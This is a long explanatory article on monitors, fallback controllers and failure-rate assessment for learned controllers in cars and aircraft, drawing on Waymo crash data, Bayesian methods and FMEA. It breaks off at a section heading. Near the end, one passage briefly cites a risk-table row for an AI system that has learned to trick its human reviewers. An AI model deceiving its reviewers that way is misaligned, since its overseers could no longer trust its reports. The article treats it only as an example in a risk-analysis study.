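# Degraded modes, monitored envelopes and fallback control for learned controllers with unknown error rates

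## What do learned controllers, safe states and degraded modes mean?

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, and whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training can produce a controller that handles situations nobody could have written rules for, but it does not reveal how often the controller will get a situation wrong. Engineers are therefore reluctant to let such a program act alone, so they add a monitor and a fallback controller. The monitor checks the system as it runs and selects which program has control. The fallback controller is a much simpler program that takes over when the monitor triggers it. The general name for this arrangement is runtime assurance.

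Suppose a learned controller is driving a car on an open road toward a broken-down truck in its lane. Many times a second, a monitor compares the distance to the truck with the speed of the car. A second controller is ready to take over, but it can only brake hard in a straight line until the car stops. While the car still has room to stop, the monitor lets the learned controller's commands through. Usually the learned controller slows in time and the braking controller never acts. If it doesn't slow in time, the monitor has to switch to the braking controller while there is still enough road left. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, a car driving at a wall. Two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, the car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash, so a monitor that only checked for contact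 would be useless.

### The control loop and where learning enters

Controllers of this kind operate in a feedback loop. A sensor measures the physical system, the controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator, such as a car's brakes, carries out the command. The sensor then measures again, whether or not the car has slowed down.

Runtime assurance adds a stage between the controller and the actuator. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the state of the system (here, distance and speed) and the controller's command, and outputs the command that reaches the brakes. The function must first keep the system within its safety limits and, within that constraint, change the controller's command as little as possible. In the car, it is a switch that either passes on the learned controller's command or applies full braking. More refined versions adjust the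 command instead of replacing it.

Much of the appeal is that none of this depends on what happens inside the learned controller, so a developer can retrain the network without verifying the braking controller again. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the mathematical model matches the real car, its tyres and the wet road. Runtime assurance is also meant to add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

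A control loop can use learned components at several places. In perception, a network turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and conventional code does the rest. In planning, a network takes such a list and picks a path and a speed. In direct control, a network outputs the steering angle and brake pressure. Some developers train a single model, called an end-to-end model, to go from camera images to steering and braking.

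Where a learned component sits in the system affects how it can fail and whether a monitor can detect the failure. A perception network can leave the truck off the list of detected objects. A planning network can receive a list that includes the truck and still plan to brake too late, and a control network can apply too little brake pressure when following a good plan. An end-to-end model can produce a bad command and may have no object list to inspect. If the monitor takes its distance reading from the same perception network that missed the truck, the road will appear empty and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

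### Fault, error, failure and hazard

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although they disagree about which word means what. The most widely used definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

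In the car, the fault might be a training set with very few examples of trucks stopped across a lane. The fault can lie dormant for months. It becomes active when the camera picks up such a truck and the computer's object list omits it. The missing entry is the error. The truck may reappear on the list a tenth of a second later, before the error has affected the car's speed. If it stays missing, the controller holds the car's speed when it should brake, and the controller has failed.

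The chain then repeats one level up. A component's failure is a fault in the system that depends on it, so a failed perception network is a fault in the car's driving system. The monitor and the braking controller are meant to stop the chain at that level, before the car as a whole fails.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines hazards as conditions that can result in harm, and risk as the probability and severity of the hazard becoming real. The hazard here is a car closing on an obstacle too fast to stop. It can arise even when every component meets its specification. For example, designers might program the radar software to discard stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for every road sign. The software then meets its specification, but the car still closes on the truck. Avizienis and colleagues would call this a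 specification fault, since they judge failure against what the system is for rather than against its written specification. Khlaaf makes the broader point that showing a system does what its makers intended does not show that it is safe.

Documents use these terms differently. Khlaaf follows a software-engineering vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an earlier error. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying the systems of large aircraft, uses "error" for a mistake by a crew member, a mechanic or a developer. Machine-learning researchers use "error" for any wrong output, which the scheme of Avizienis and colleagues classes as a failure of the component. That scheme suits learned controllers well because it has a separate word for a wrong internal state that has not yet done any damage.

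### Wear, design faults and learned models

Hardware wears out or breaks by chance, as when a hose cracks, a bearing seizes or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but a manufacturer can run a thousand of them, count the failures and calculate a rate. Car makers work to the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which opens with a vocabulary. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the standard as saying that random hardware failures occur unpredictably over a part's life and "follow a probability distribution".

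Design faults, by contrast, cause what the standard calls systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace an October 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the readings of the angle at which air meets the wing. A fault like this involves no wear. It is present in every copy of the software from delivery and produces a failure whenever the triggering situation arises.

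Avizienis and colleagues observe, however, that rare combinations of internal state and outside requests trigger most of the design faults left in large programs. Engineers struggle to reproduce the resulting failures, which look random from outside.

A second identical brake circuit protects against a cracked hose because hoses crack more or less independently. If a program has a reproducible design fault, however, running a second copy gives no protection against it, because both copies will fail on the same input.

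Sources disagree on whether a learned model's mistakes are systematic, like software failures, or random, like part failures. Khlaaf classes them as systematic and argues that techniques built on random part failures suit them even less than they suit ordinary software. *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on deep learning in small connected devices, argues that deep learning is probabilistic, so the standards' assumption that software has only systematic faults no longer holds. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* agrees, reasoning that all learned models are stochastic and so subject to random errors. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) finds that learned models have new kinds of faults, which can be in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, but that they fail as most software does, by giving an incorrect output for some input.

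Separating the model from its surroundings resolves much of this disagreement. Training involves randomness, for instance in which examples the developers happened to collect. Once training ends and the network's parameters stay fixed, the same image normally gives the same output. (Controllers that keep learning in service, or that draw their outputs at random, are exceptions.) A second copy of the network will miss the same truck, so the failure is systematic by the standard's own definition. Which images turn up on the road, and how often, remains random.

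Littlewood and Rushby already treat ordinary software this way. They define the probability of failure on demand as the share of failures in an imagined endless series of situations, drawn independently and as often as they occur in real use. A learned controller also has such a probability, but it depends on the operational profile, the mix of situations the controller meets, so it changes when the car moves to a city with different trucks. A bearing's failure rate also depends on conditions, but an engineer can list them, such as load and temperature. Nobody has a comparable list for the images that make a network miss a truck. Retraining the network to fix one such miss can also change its behaviour on images it used to handle well, while replacing a bearing seldom has such side effects.

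### Safe states, and systems that lack one

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and hold without danger. In an example from ISO's vocabulary, a system compares two temperature sensors, and if they differ by 5 °C or more, it treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. According to the same entry, this check can fail if both sensors drift together, because the difference stays small and the system does not switch.

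Avizienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The air brakes of a heavy truck fit this definition. Air pressure holds the brakes off against springs, so when a line splits and the pressure drops, the springs apply the brakes.

Learned controllers have no equivalent of the spring. A network that misses the truck keeps issuing commands in the normal format at the normal rate, and a wrong command looks much like a right one. Avizienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure. Something outside the network has to detect it, and that detector can fail by not acting when it should (a missed detection) or by acting when it need not (a false alarm).

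A fail-operational system keeps delivering its full function after a fault. Some aircraft carry three identical navigation units and a circuit that compares their outputs. When one unit drifts, the circuit rejects its output and navigation continues using the other two. If a second unit fails, the two remaining outputs differ and the circuit cannot determine which is correct, so the system switches itself off.

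A system that degrades gracefully responds to a fault by continuing in a degraded mode, with reduced function, rather than shutting down. The chipmaker NXP's *Functional Safety is key to ensure that products operate safely* describes electric power steering whose control unit malfunctions halfway through a left turn. With enough redundancy, the steering still provides reduced assistance, so the driver can move the car somewhere safe. Degraded modes can range from slightly slower service to emergency service only, and designers have to choose among them before a fault occurs.

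All of this is easier when switching the system off is safe. A nuclear reactor's protection system has a single response, which is to shut the reactor down. A car can stop, and a stationary car is usually safer than one with a broken controller, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is still dangerous. An aircraft in flight has no comparable option, because it needs its flight controls to stay in the air and to land. The FAA therefore counts loss of function as a failure, as well as malfunction, and generally classes any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic.

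This limits what a monitor can do on its own. Littlewood and Rushby describe monitors on aircraft subsystems that raise an alarm when the main channel misbehaves. Other systems then ignore that channel's output, so the malfunction becomes a loss of function. That loss may still be dangerous, so the larger system has to make up for it, perhaps with a second autopilot or another source of air data. In the car, the braking controller makes up for the loss.

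Aviation therefore uses "fail-safe" in its own sense, which is that the aircraft should keep flying after a failure. The FAA's fail-safe design concept requires designers to assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic.

### Targets per hour and per demand

Engineers specify how rare a dangerous failure must be in one of two units. A function that runs all the time, such as driving the car, gets a target per hour or per mile. A function that runs only when called on, such as the braking controller, gets a target per demand.

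The main protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a well-documented per-demand target. The system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³ (one in a thousand), rather than fault-free code, which nobody thought it plausible to claim.

If demands arrive at a known average rate, the two units can be converted, because the failure rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. A reactor that needed to trip once a year, with a protection system that just met its target, would miss one trip per thousand years on average. In the car, each time the learned controller fails to brake for an obstacle, it places a demand on the monitor and the braking controller. A learned controller that fails more often places more demands on the same fallback, so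 the fallback also fails more often.

For large aircraft, the FAA permits lower failure rates for more severe outcomes. A major failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability of at most around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which causes serious or fatal injuries to a few people, and 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for a catastrophic one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The regulatory term for this last probability is "extremely improbable".

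Littlewood and Rushby explain the last figure with an imagined fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic conditions in each of ten systems, or 100 altogether. For none of these to be expected during the fleet's lifetime, each must occur at a rate of no more than about 1 / (100 × 10⁷), or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour.

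At exactly that rate, any one condition has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring during the fleet's life, but the expected number of events across all hundred conditions is one. For a fleet ten times larger, the expected number would be ten.

The FAA's historical account derives the same number differently. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both derivations therefore rely on a round figure of a hundred that was not based on a count. The FAA defends the 10⁻⁹ figure on the grounds that aircraft built under this guidance have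 proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA does not treat a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also does not normally accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, even if the calculated probability is low. The figures apply only to contributors that are "statistically controllable", such as parts with a known failure rate. For complex systems and their software, the FAA relies instead on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation.

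A learned controller fits neither treatment well. It has no catalogue failure rate, and no written requirement for each thing it does that a reviewer could check against the code. Waiting for failures in service is also little help, because at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to expect one.

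## Why is a learned controller's error rate unknown?

When engineers cannot look up a failure rate, they can try to measure it by running the controller and counting its failures, but this works badly for dangerous failures. A controller good enough to deploy has so few of these that testers have almost nothing to count, and any rate they measure holds only for the software and conditions they tested.

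### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a controller fails with the same probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. A trial can be an hour of flight, a mile of road or one demand on a braking system. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

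If a controller completes n trials without a failure, its failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Three thousand demands without a failure would support a bound of one failure per thousand demands, the target for the Sizewell B protection system. The confidence level means that if the true probability were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the controller has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

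The rule requires three billion failure-free hours for the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby's hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft flies about ten million hours in its lifetime, so the test would take the lifetimes of 300 such fleets. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses a target ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years with one unit on test or 114 years with 10,000 units.

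Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model, which uses the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers test it and fix bugs to extrapolate the failure rate of the final version. They fitted a simple model to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. Flight software that takes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. On the fitted curve, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

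Running tests faster than real time helps only when inputs arrive slowly. Butler and Finelli estimate an expected test time of 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A fallback controller that acts a few times a year is closer to that case than the learned controller is, so testers can check the fallback's per-demand target if their simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

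Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), they concluded that some requirements, known as "ultra-high reliability", are so strict that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can by itself give enough confidence that a system meets them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

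All of this applies to conventional controllers too. But machine learning rules out most of the other established ways of gaining assurance, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so the case for a learned controller depends more on its test record.

### What 270 million driverless miles can settle

Cars have an easier benchmark than aircraft because human drivers crash fairly often. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) applied the same rule to ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The best-known calculation for deaths is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. Zhao and colleagues reproduce its figures.

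| Event | Human rate | Event-free driving needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash mainly caused by the driver, San Francisco | 1 in 30,829 miles | 92,355 miles |
| The same, with a meaningful risk of injury | 1 in 170,054 miles | about 510,000 miles |
| Death, United States, 2013 | 1 in 92 million miles | 275 million miles |

The last row assumes that nobody dies during the test. A fleet only 20 per cent safer than human drivers would still have fatal crashes, and Kalra and Paddock found that showing that it was safer would take about five billion miles of driving. Over that distance, one would expect 43 deaths from the fleet and 54 from human drivers, a difference barely large enough to be statistically significant.

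By the end of June 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, almost the distance in the last row. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's total of roughly 180 crashes is enough to estimate its rate to within about 15 per cent. The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, based on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower.

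Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, which works out at about three crashes instead of 58. Three crashes are enough to show that the rate is below the human one, but too few to estimate it precisely. It could be anywhere from roughly 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides some outside confirmation. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, although the cars did worse than people in Austin. The 64 crashes were spread over four cities, so the Austin result probably rests on few of them. Waymo later counted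 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, using a different measure and many more miles.

Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused about three deaths over the distance the fleet has driven, so even a record of no deaths would barely support a claim that the fleet matches their rate. That rate also covers freeways and country roads, while the Waymo analysis covers city streets. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because it says it has too few miles for a significant result.

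The total is also weak evidence about the software now in the cars. Waymo pools all its releases, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Comparing the totals with those Waymo gave for December 2025 suggests that its cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week across four cities in the first half of 2026. At that pace, cars running a new release would be in two or three injury crashes a week, enough to estimate a rough rate within a few weeks. But the release would have to stay in service for half a year before even one serious-injury crash would be expected.

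The error rate is also hard to estimate on new roads. The December edition excluded Atlanta because the cars had driven too little there, but the June figures include 8.6 million miles in the city. Freeways are still excluded for the same reason, and none of the five cities gets appreciable snow.

### The rate depends on the conditions too

A learned controller's failure rate holds only for one operational profile. The simplest way to write this is to divide driving into m conditions, such as dry daylight or heavy rain at night. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of all miles and the controller fails at rate rᵢ in it, the overall rate is

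R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

The shares add up to one, and together they form the operational profile.

A hypothetical car has one dangerous failure per million miles in ordinary conditions and 20 per million in heavy rain at night. If rainy nights make up 5 per cent of its miles, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per million miles. The operator then moves the car to a wetter city and a night shift, where rainy nights make up 25 per cent. The overall rate nearly triples to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75 per million miles, even though the software and its failure rate in each condition are unchanged.

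Real rates also vary by city. Waymo's injury-crash rate runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies even more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so comparing Waymo's rate with the national average would mean little.

A fleet-wide rate may not hold for any one car either. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, notes that some cars will be driven mainly in light traffic and others mainly in crowded cities and bad weather. A developer can meet an average target by doing well in the conditions where most miles are driven, even if the few cars that mostly drive in hard conditions fail far more often than the target allows. Popov proposes that each car combine its own record of where it drives with failure rates learned from the whole fleet, but looked for accident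 databases in the US, the UK and Germany detailed enough to try this out and found none.

### Software updates and drift

An update changes the rᵢ, and it may lower some while raising others. Strictly, n in the 3/n rule then goes back to zero. Carrying old miles over to a new version requires an argument that the new version is no worse, and the old miles cannot supply that argument. (What a developer owes the regulator after an update is a separate matter.)

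The error rate can also change while the software stays the same. Rainy nights may become more common, which changes the share of each condition. A condition may also change, as when a new kind of delivery vehicle appears on familiar streets and the network often fails to recognise it. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that if the failure probability varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. That makes a problem that was already intractable with a constant rate even harder.

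An operator relying on crash counts alone can detect drift quickly in common events but hardly at all in rare ones. Suppose the old rate predicts five crashes over some distance. Ten is a reasonable alarm level, because chance alone produces ten or more only about three times in a hundred. If the rate has really doubled, the count will reach ten a little over half the time. At Waymo's rate, five expected injury crashes take about 7.5 million miles, or two weeks of driving for its fleet. Five expected serious-injury crashes take about 450 million miles, or two and a half years. Operators therefore have to assume that the rates of common and rare events move together.

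### Conservative Bayesian inference and Popov's objection

The 3/n rule uses only the test record. Bayesian inference lets an assessor include other evidence by stating, before the test, how likely each possible failure rate is. The test results then update this distribution, called the prior. When the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which hardly anyone can justify in full.

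Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information. In the version Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor states a belief such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is no worse than a goal g", plus a lower bound on the rate that no real car could beat. Infinitely many priors fit these two constraints. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

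For a clean record and a claim that the rate is below some bound b, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the 90 per cent exactly at g and the other 10 per cent just beyond b, where a substandard car is hardest to expose by testing. The odds in favour of the claim then grow by a simple rule:

odds after n clean miles = odds before × e^((b − g)n)

Let b be the human fatality rate and g a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the controller achieves g has odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 per cent confidence, or 19 to 1, the assessor only has to roughly double those odds, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent sure has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two. Neither assessor can use this method to claim a rate better than g, however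 long the test.

The 69 million figure is only as reliable as the initial 90 per cent belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple safety channels, built without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. The belief would then be mostly about the monitor and the fallback controller.

The method also covers updates and new cities, where the assessor must also state how sure they are that the new version or place is no worse. Suppose the old version has 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain, all of them count towards the new version. With 1 per cent doubt, the new version needs about 19 million new clean miles, and with 20 per cent doubt it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the strong belief about the goal applied only to the old version.

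Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, estimate the chance that a system will get through its next period of operation without a mishap, which is a more limited claim than a bound on its error rate for all time. After any mishap-free period, an assessor who started 90 per cent sure that the system has no dangerous design faults can be about 94 per cent confident that five times as much further operation will also be mishap-free. If a factory keeps adding cars at a steady pace, the growing fleet will do that much operation in only about a year and a half after one clean year. Few people would believe that a neural network has no dangerous faults, but the method also allows for a tiny probability of failure instead.

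Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to the single rate used in these calculations. He estimates a separate rate for each driving condition, and also estimates the mix of conditions. In one example with five conditions, the worst has an expected accident rate of 0.0066 per mile, and the assessor expects 10 per cent of driving to take place there.

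Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. The estimated rate falls in every condition, and in the worst one it drops to 0.0047 accidents per mile. But the cars drove 127 of their 500 miles in that condition, so its expected share of future driving rises to about 23 per cent. Weighting the new rates by the new shares raises the overall forecast from 0.0023 to about 0.0025 accidents per mile, even though the cars had no accidents.

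After the same 500 accident-free miles, confidence that the rate is below 0.002 rises from 41 to 56 per cent under a model with a single rate, but falls to 36 per cent in Popov's model. Conservative Bayesian inference gives 54 per cent, so it is less cautious here than Popov's model, although it is supposed to be safer. If there are two accidents in the 500 miles, it gives only about 0.003 per cent, against 34 per cent in Popov's model. Popov (2026) calls the difference in the accident-free case small and the reaction to two accidents "massively conservative" in the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

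Popov acknowledges that the example is contrived, and it depends on treating the 500 test miles as a sample of future use. If the developer deliberately sent the cars to difficult streets, the mix of test miles doesn't show where customers will drive. If we keep the original shares, the same clean miles lower the forecast from 0.0023 to 0.0020. Popov also assumes that a clean mile in one condition is no evidence about the others, while a single-rate model in effect counts it equally for all of them. Since one fault can show up in several conditions, a clean mile in one is probably some evidence about the others, but weaker evidence than it is about its own condition.

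Defenders of the single rate can also reply that the guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference applies only to a rate that stays constant, so Popov's example falls outside it. Zhao and colleagues had already treated a move to new conditions as a separate problem, and they defend the harsh response to accidents as being in the interest of public safety. Popov concedes that the average mix of conditions may stay stable for a large, established fleet. Dividing the data also leaves fewer crashes for each estimate. About three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, split among even five conditions, would leave some conditions with none.

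Popov is right that a single rate measured in one mix of conditions cannot be applied to another. For injury crashes, a large fleet has enough data to estimate a separate rate for each condition. For deaths, the separate estimates would depend mostly on prior beliefs, so they seem no more trustworthy than the single rate.

### Wrong outputs and harm

Developers can count a network's wrong outputs by the thousand, but they cannot use them in place of crashes because the two rates can differ by many orders of magnitude. Popov cites research in which object detectors find only about 80 per cent of objects. Most misses do not cause a crash because they last a fraction of a second or concern something that is not in the way.

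A learned controller causes harm only if the car meets a situation where the network's output matters, the network is wrong for long enough, the monitor and fallback controller fail to step in, and the resulting failure hurts someone. The harm rate is the frequency of situations where the output matters, multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. A fault tree needs these numbers, and the error rate from a test set is not one of them. Multiplying error rates for single images does not give the probability of a one-second miss either, because a network that misses a truck in one image will probably miss it in the next.

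Disengagements, when a test driver or the system ends automated driving, are often counted as a substitute for crashes. Jäger and colleagues analysed those of Waymo's San Francisco cars with test drivers. Disengagements due to perception errors levelled off at about one per car every four years. They became more frequent per mile in cars with more than 18,000 miles. Over a different period, Waymo's driverless cars in the city had 21 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, and Jäger and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five. In most of the 21, another vehicle had run into a stationary Waymo. Neither count could be used to predict the other. A disengagement rate also depends on how cautious the test drivers are, and Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on its trend.

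Bishop and colleagues describe the choice of which events to count. Safety engineers would usually prefer to count potential accidents, such as a car leaving its assigned safety limits, because these are more frequent than injuries and closer to harm than a missed object, but often the logs include only serious accidents. Even with good logs, halving the number of objects the network misses halves the harm only if the monitor catches the remaining misses as often as before, and those may well be the ones that are also hardest for the monitor to catch.

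## How do failure-mode and fault-tree analysis cope with a statistical model?

A missed object leads to a crash only if other things also go wrong, and safety engineers have two standard methods for tracing such combinations. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each way a part can fail and works forward to the consequences. Fault-tree analysis starts from an accident and works backward to the combinations of events that could produce it. Both use failure rates in their calculations, which is a problem for a learned controller whose error rate is unknown.

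### The columns of an FMEA table

An FMEA is a table that a team of specialists fills in while a product is still in design. The standard IEC 60812 and a car-industry handbook prescribe the columns and the order of work, according to *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025). Each row holds one failure mode, a specific way a part could fail to do its job. The row also records the effect on the system, the underlying cause and a measure tied to that cause, according to *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024). The team then rates each row for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed). They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number and attend first to the rows with the highest numbers.

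For a brake hose, the failure mode might be a leak, the cause rubbing against a bracket, the effect a longer stopping distance and the measure a pressure warning light. The supplier's records give the occurrence rating. The same columns for a learned obstacle detector could look like this, if the car also has a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Possible check |
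|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: a truck is absent from the object list | Few training images of trucks across a lane | It does not brake | Lidar return with no matching object |
| Invented: the list contains a truck that is not there | A shadow, or a picture on a billboard | It brakes hard and a following car may hit it | No lidar return at that position |
| Misplaced: the truck is 60 metres away and the list gives 80 | An unusually small truck, a tilted camera | It brakes too late | Lidar distance disagrees |
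| Late: the truck appears on the list after a second's delay | Low contrast, an overloaded computer | At 30 metres per second, it loses 30 metres of road | Time stamps, for computer delays only |
| Confidently wrong: the network labels the truck an overhead sign, with 99 per cent confidence | An unfamiliar object, badly calibrated confidence | It drives on | Lidar, since a check on confidence would pass |

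The failure-mode, effect and severity columns keep their meaning for a statistical model. The severity of a car's collision with a truck depends on the car's speed and mass, regardless of why it didn't brake. Each row also needs to specify how long the failure lasts, because most brief misses are harmless.

Causes of failure are less certain for a network than for a mechanical part. An engineer can cut open a leaking hose and see the worn spot, but a shortage of training images is only a hypothesis about why a network missed a truck, and testing it means retraining the network. The detection rating still works for simple checks, such as one for a frozen camera image. It is harder to assign to a comparison with lidar, which has its own miss rate that also depends on the scene.

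The occurrence rating is based on how often a failure happens, so, like the failure rate, it holds for only one operational profile. A radiotherapy report, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), uses a ten-point scale on which a failure in 0.01 per cent of cases gets rank 1 and a failure in 0.02 per cent gets rank 2. A hypothetical car's detector might miss one obstacle in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog, with obstacles equally common in both. In clear weather it would get rank 1. If the car spends 1 per cent of its hours in fog, its average miss rate rises to 0.11 per cent, and on a foggier coast, with 5 per cent, it would be 0.51 per cent.

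Since nobody can list all the conditions that matter to a network, the team has to guess the occurrence rating, and the guess may be too vague to affect the ranking. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills in a row for an AI system that has learned to trick its human reviewers. It rates severity as catastrophic, the chance of detection as extremely low, and occurrence as "Low but non-zero". The paper calls the resulting score extreme, but that score must come almost entirely from the severity and detection ratings.

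Some newer tables have no occurrence column. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, analyses a pedestrian detector with columns for the type of error, the weakness behind it, the cause, the countermeasures and a metric for each countermeasure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list causes, warning signals and controls for a dozen failure modes. Readers cannot use such a table to rank failure modes by expected harm, but they can still use it to find gaps. Neither of Burton's rows for incorrect classification has a countermeasure that works during operation, so all the protection has to come from training.

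### Triggering conditions in place of broken parts

When the hypothetical detector misses a truck in fog, the camera, the computer and the network are all working as built. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so the car industry has a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers the risk from a function that works as designed but is not good enough, and from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

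The standard replaces the broken part with an insufficiency and a triggering condition. An insufficiency is a weakness in the function, such as poor recognition in low-contrast images, and a triggering condition is something in the scene that exposes the weakness, such as fog. In Burton's causal model, limits in the training data or the network's design cause an insufficiency, a triggering condition turns it into a wrong output, and the wrong output becomes a failure if later processing does not compensate for it. This is Avizienis and colleagues' chain from fault to error to failure, where the dormant fault is a gap in what the network learned.

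Engineers can split the missing occurrence figure into the frequency of fog and the probability of a miss in fog. They can take the first from weather records and estimate the second from tests in artificial fog, without waiting for a truck to stop across a lane on a foggy day.

According to Burton, the standard also requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a maximum failure rate, and validation targets, which are the test results that support it. But the criterion depends on how likely each possible input is within the operational design domain, and Burton concedes that nobody can fully characterise this distribution for a task like driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation. Treating fog as a separate triggering condition helps only with failures that fog causes, and those caused by conditions nobody has thought of remain among the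 unknown failures.

### Unsafe commands from working parts

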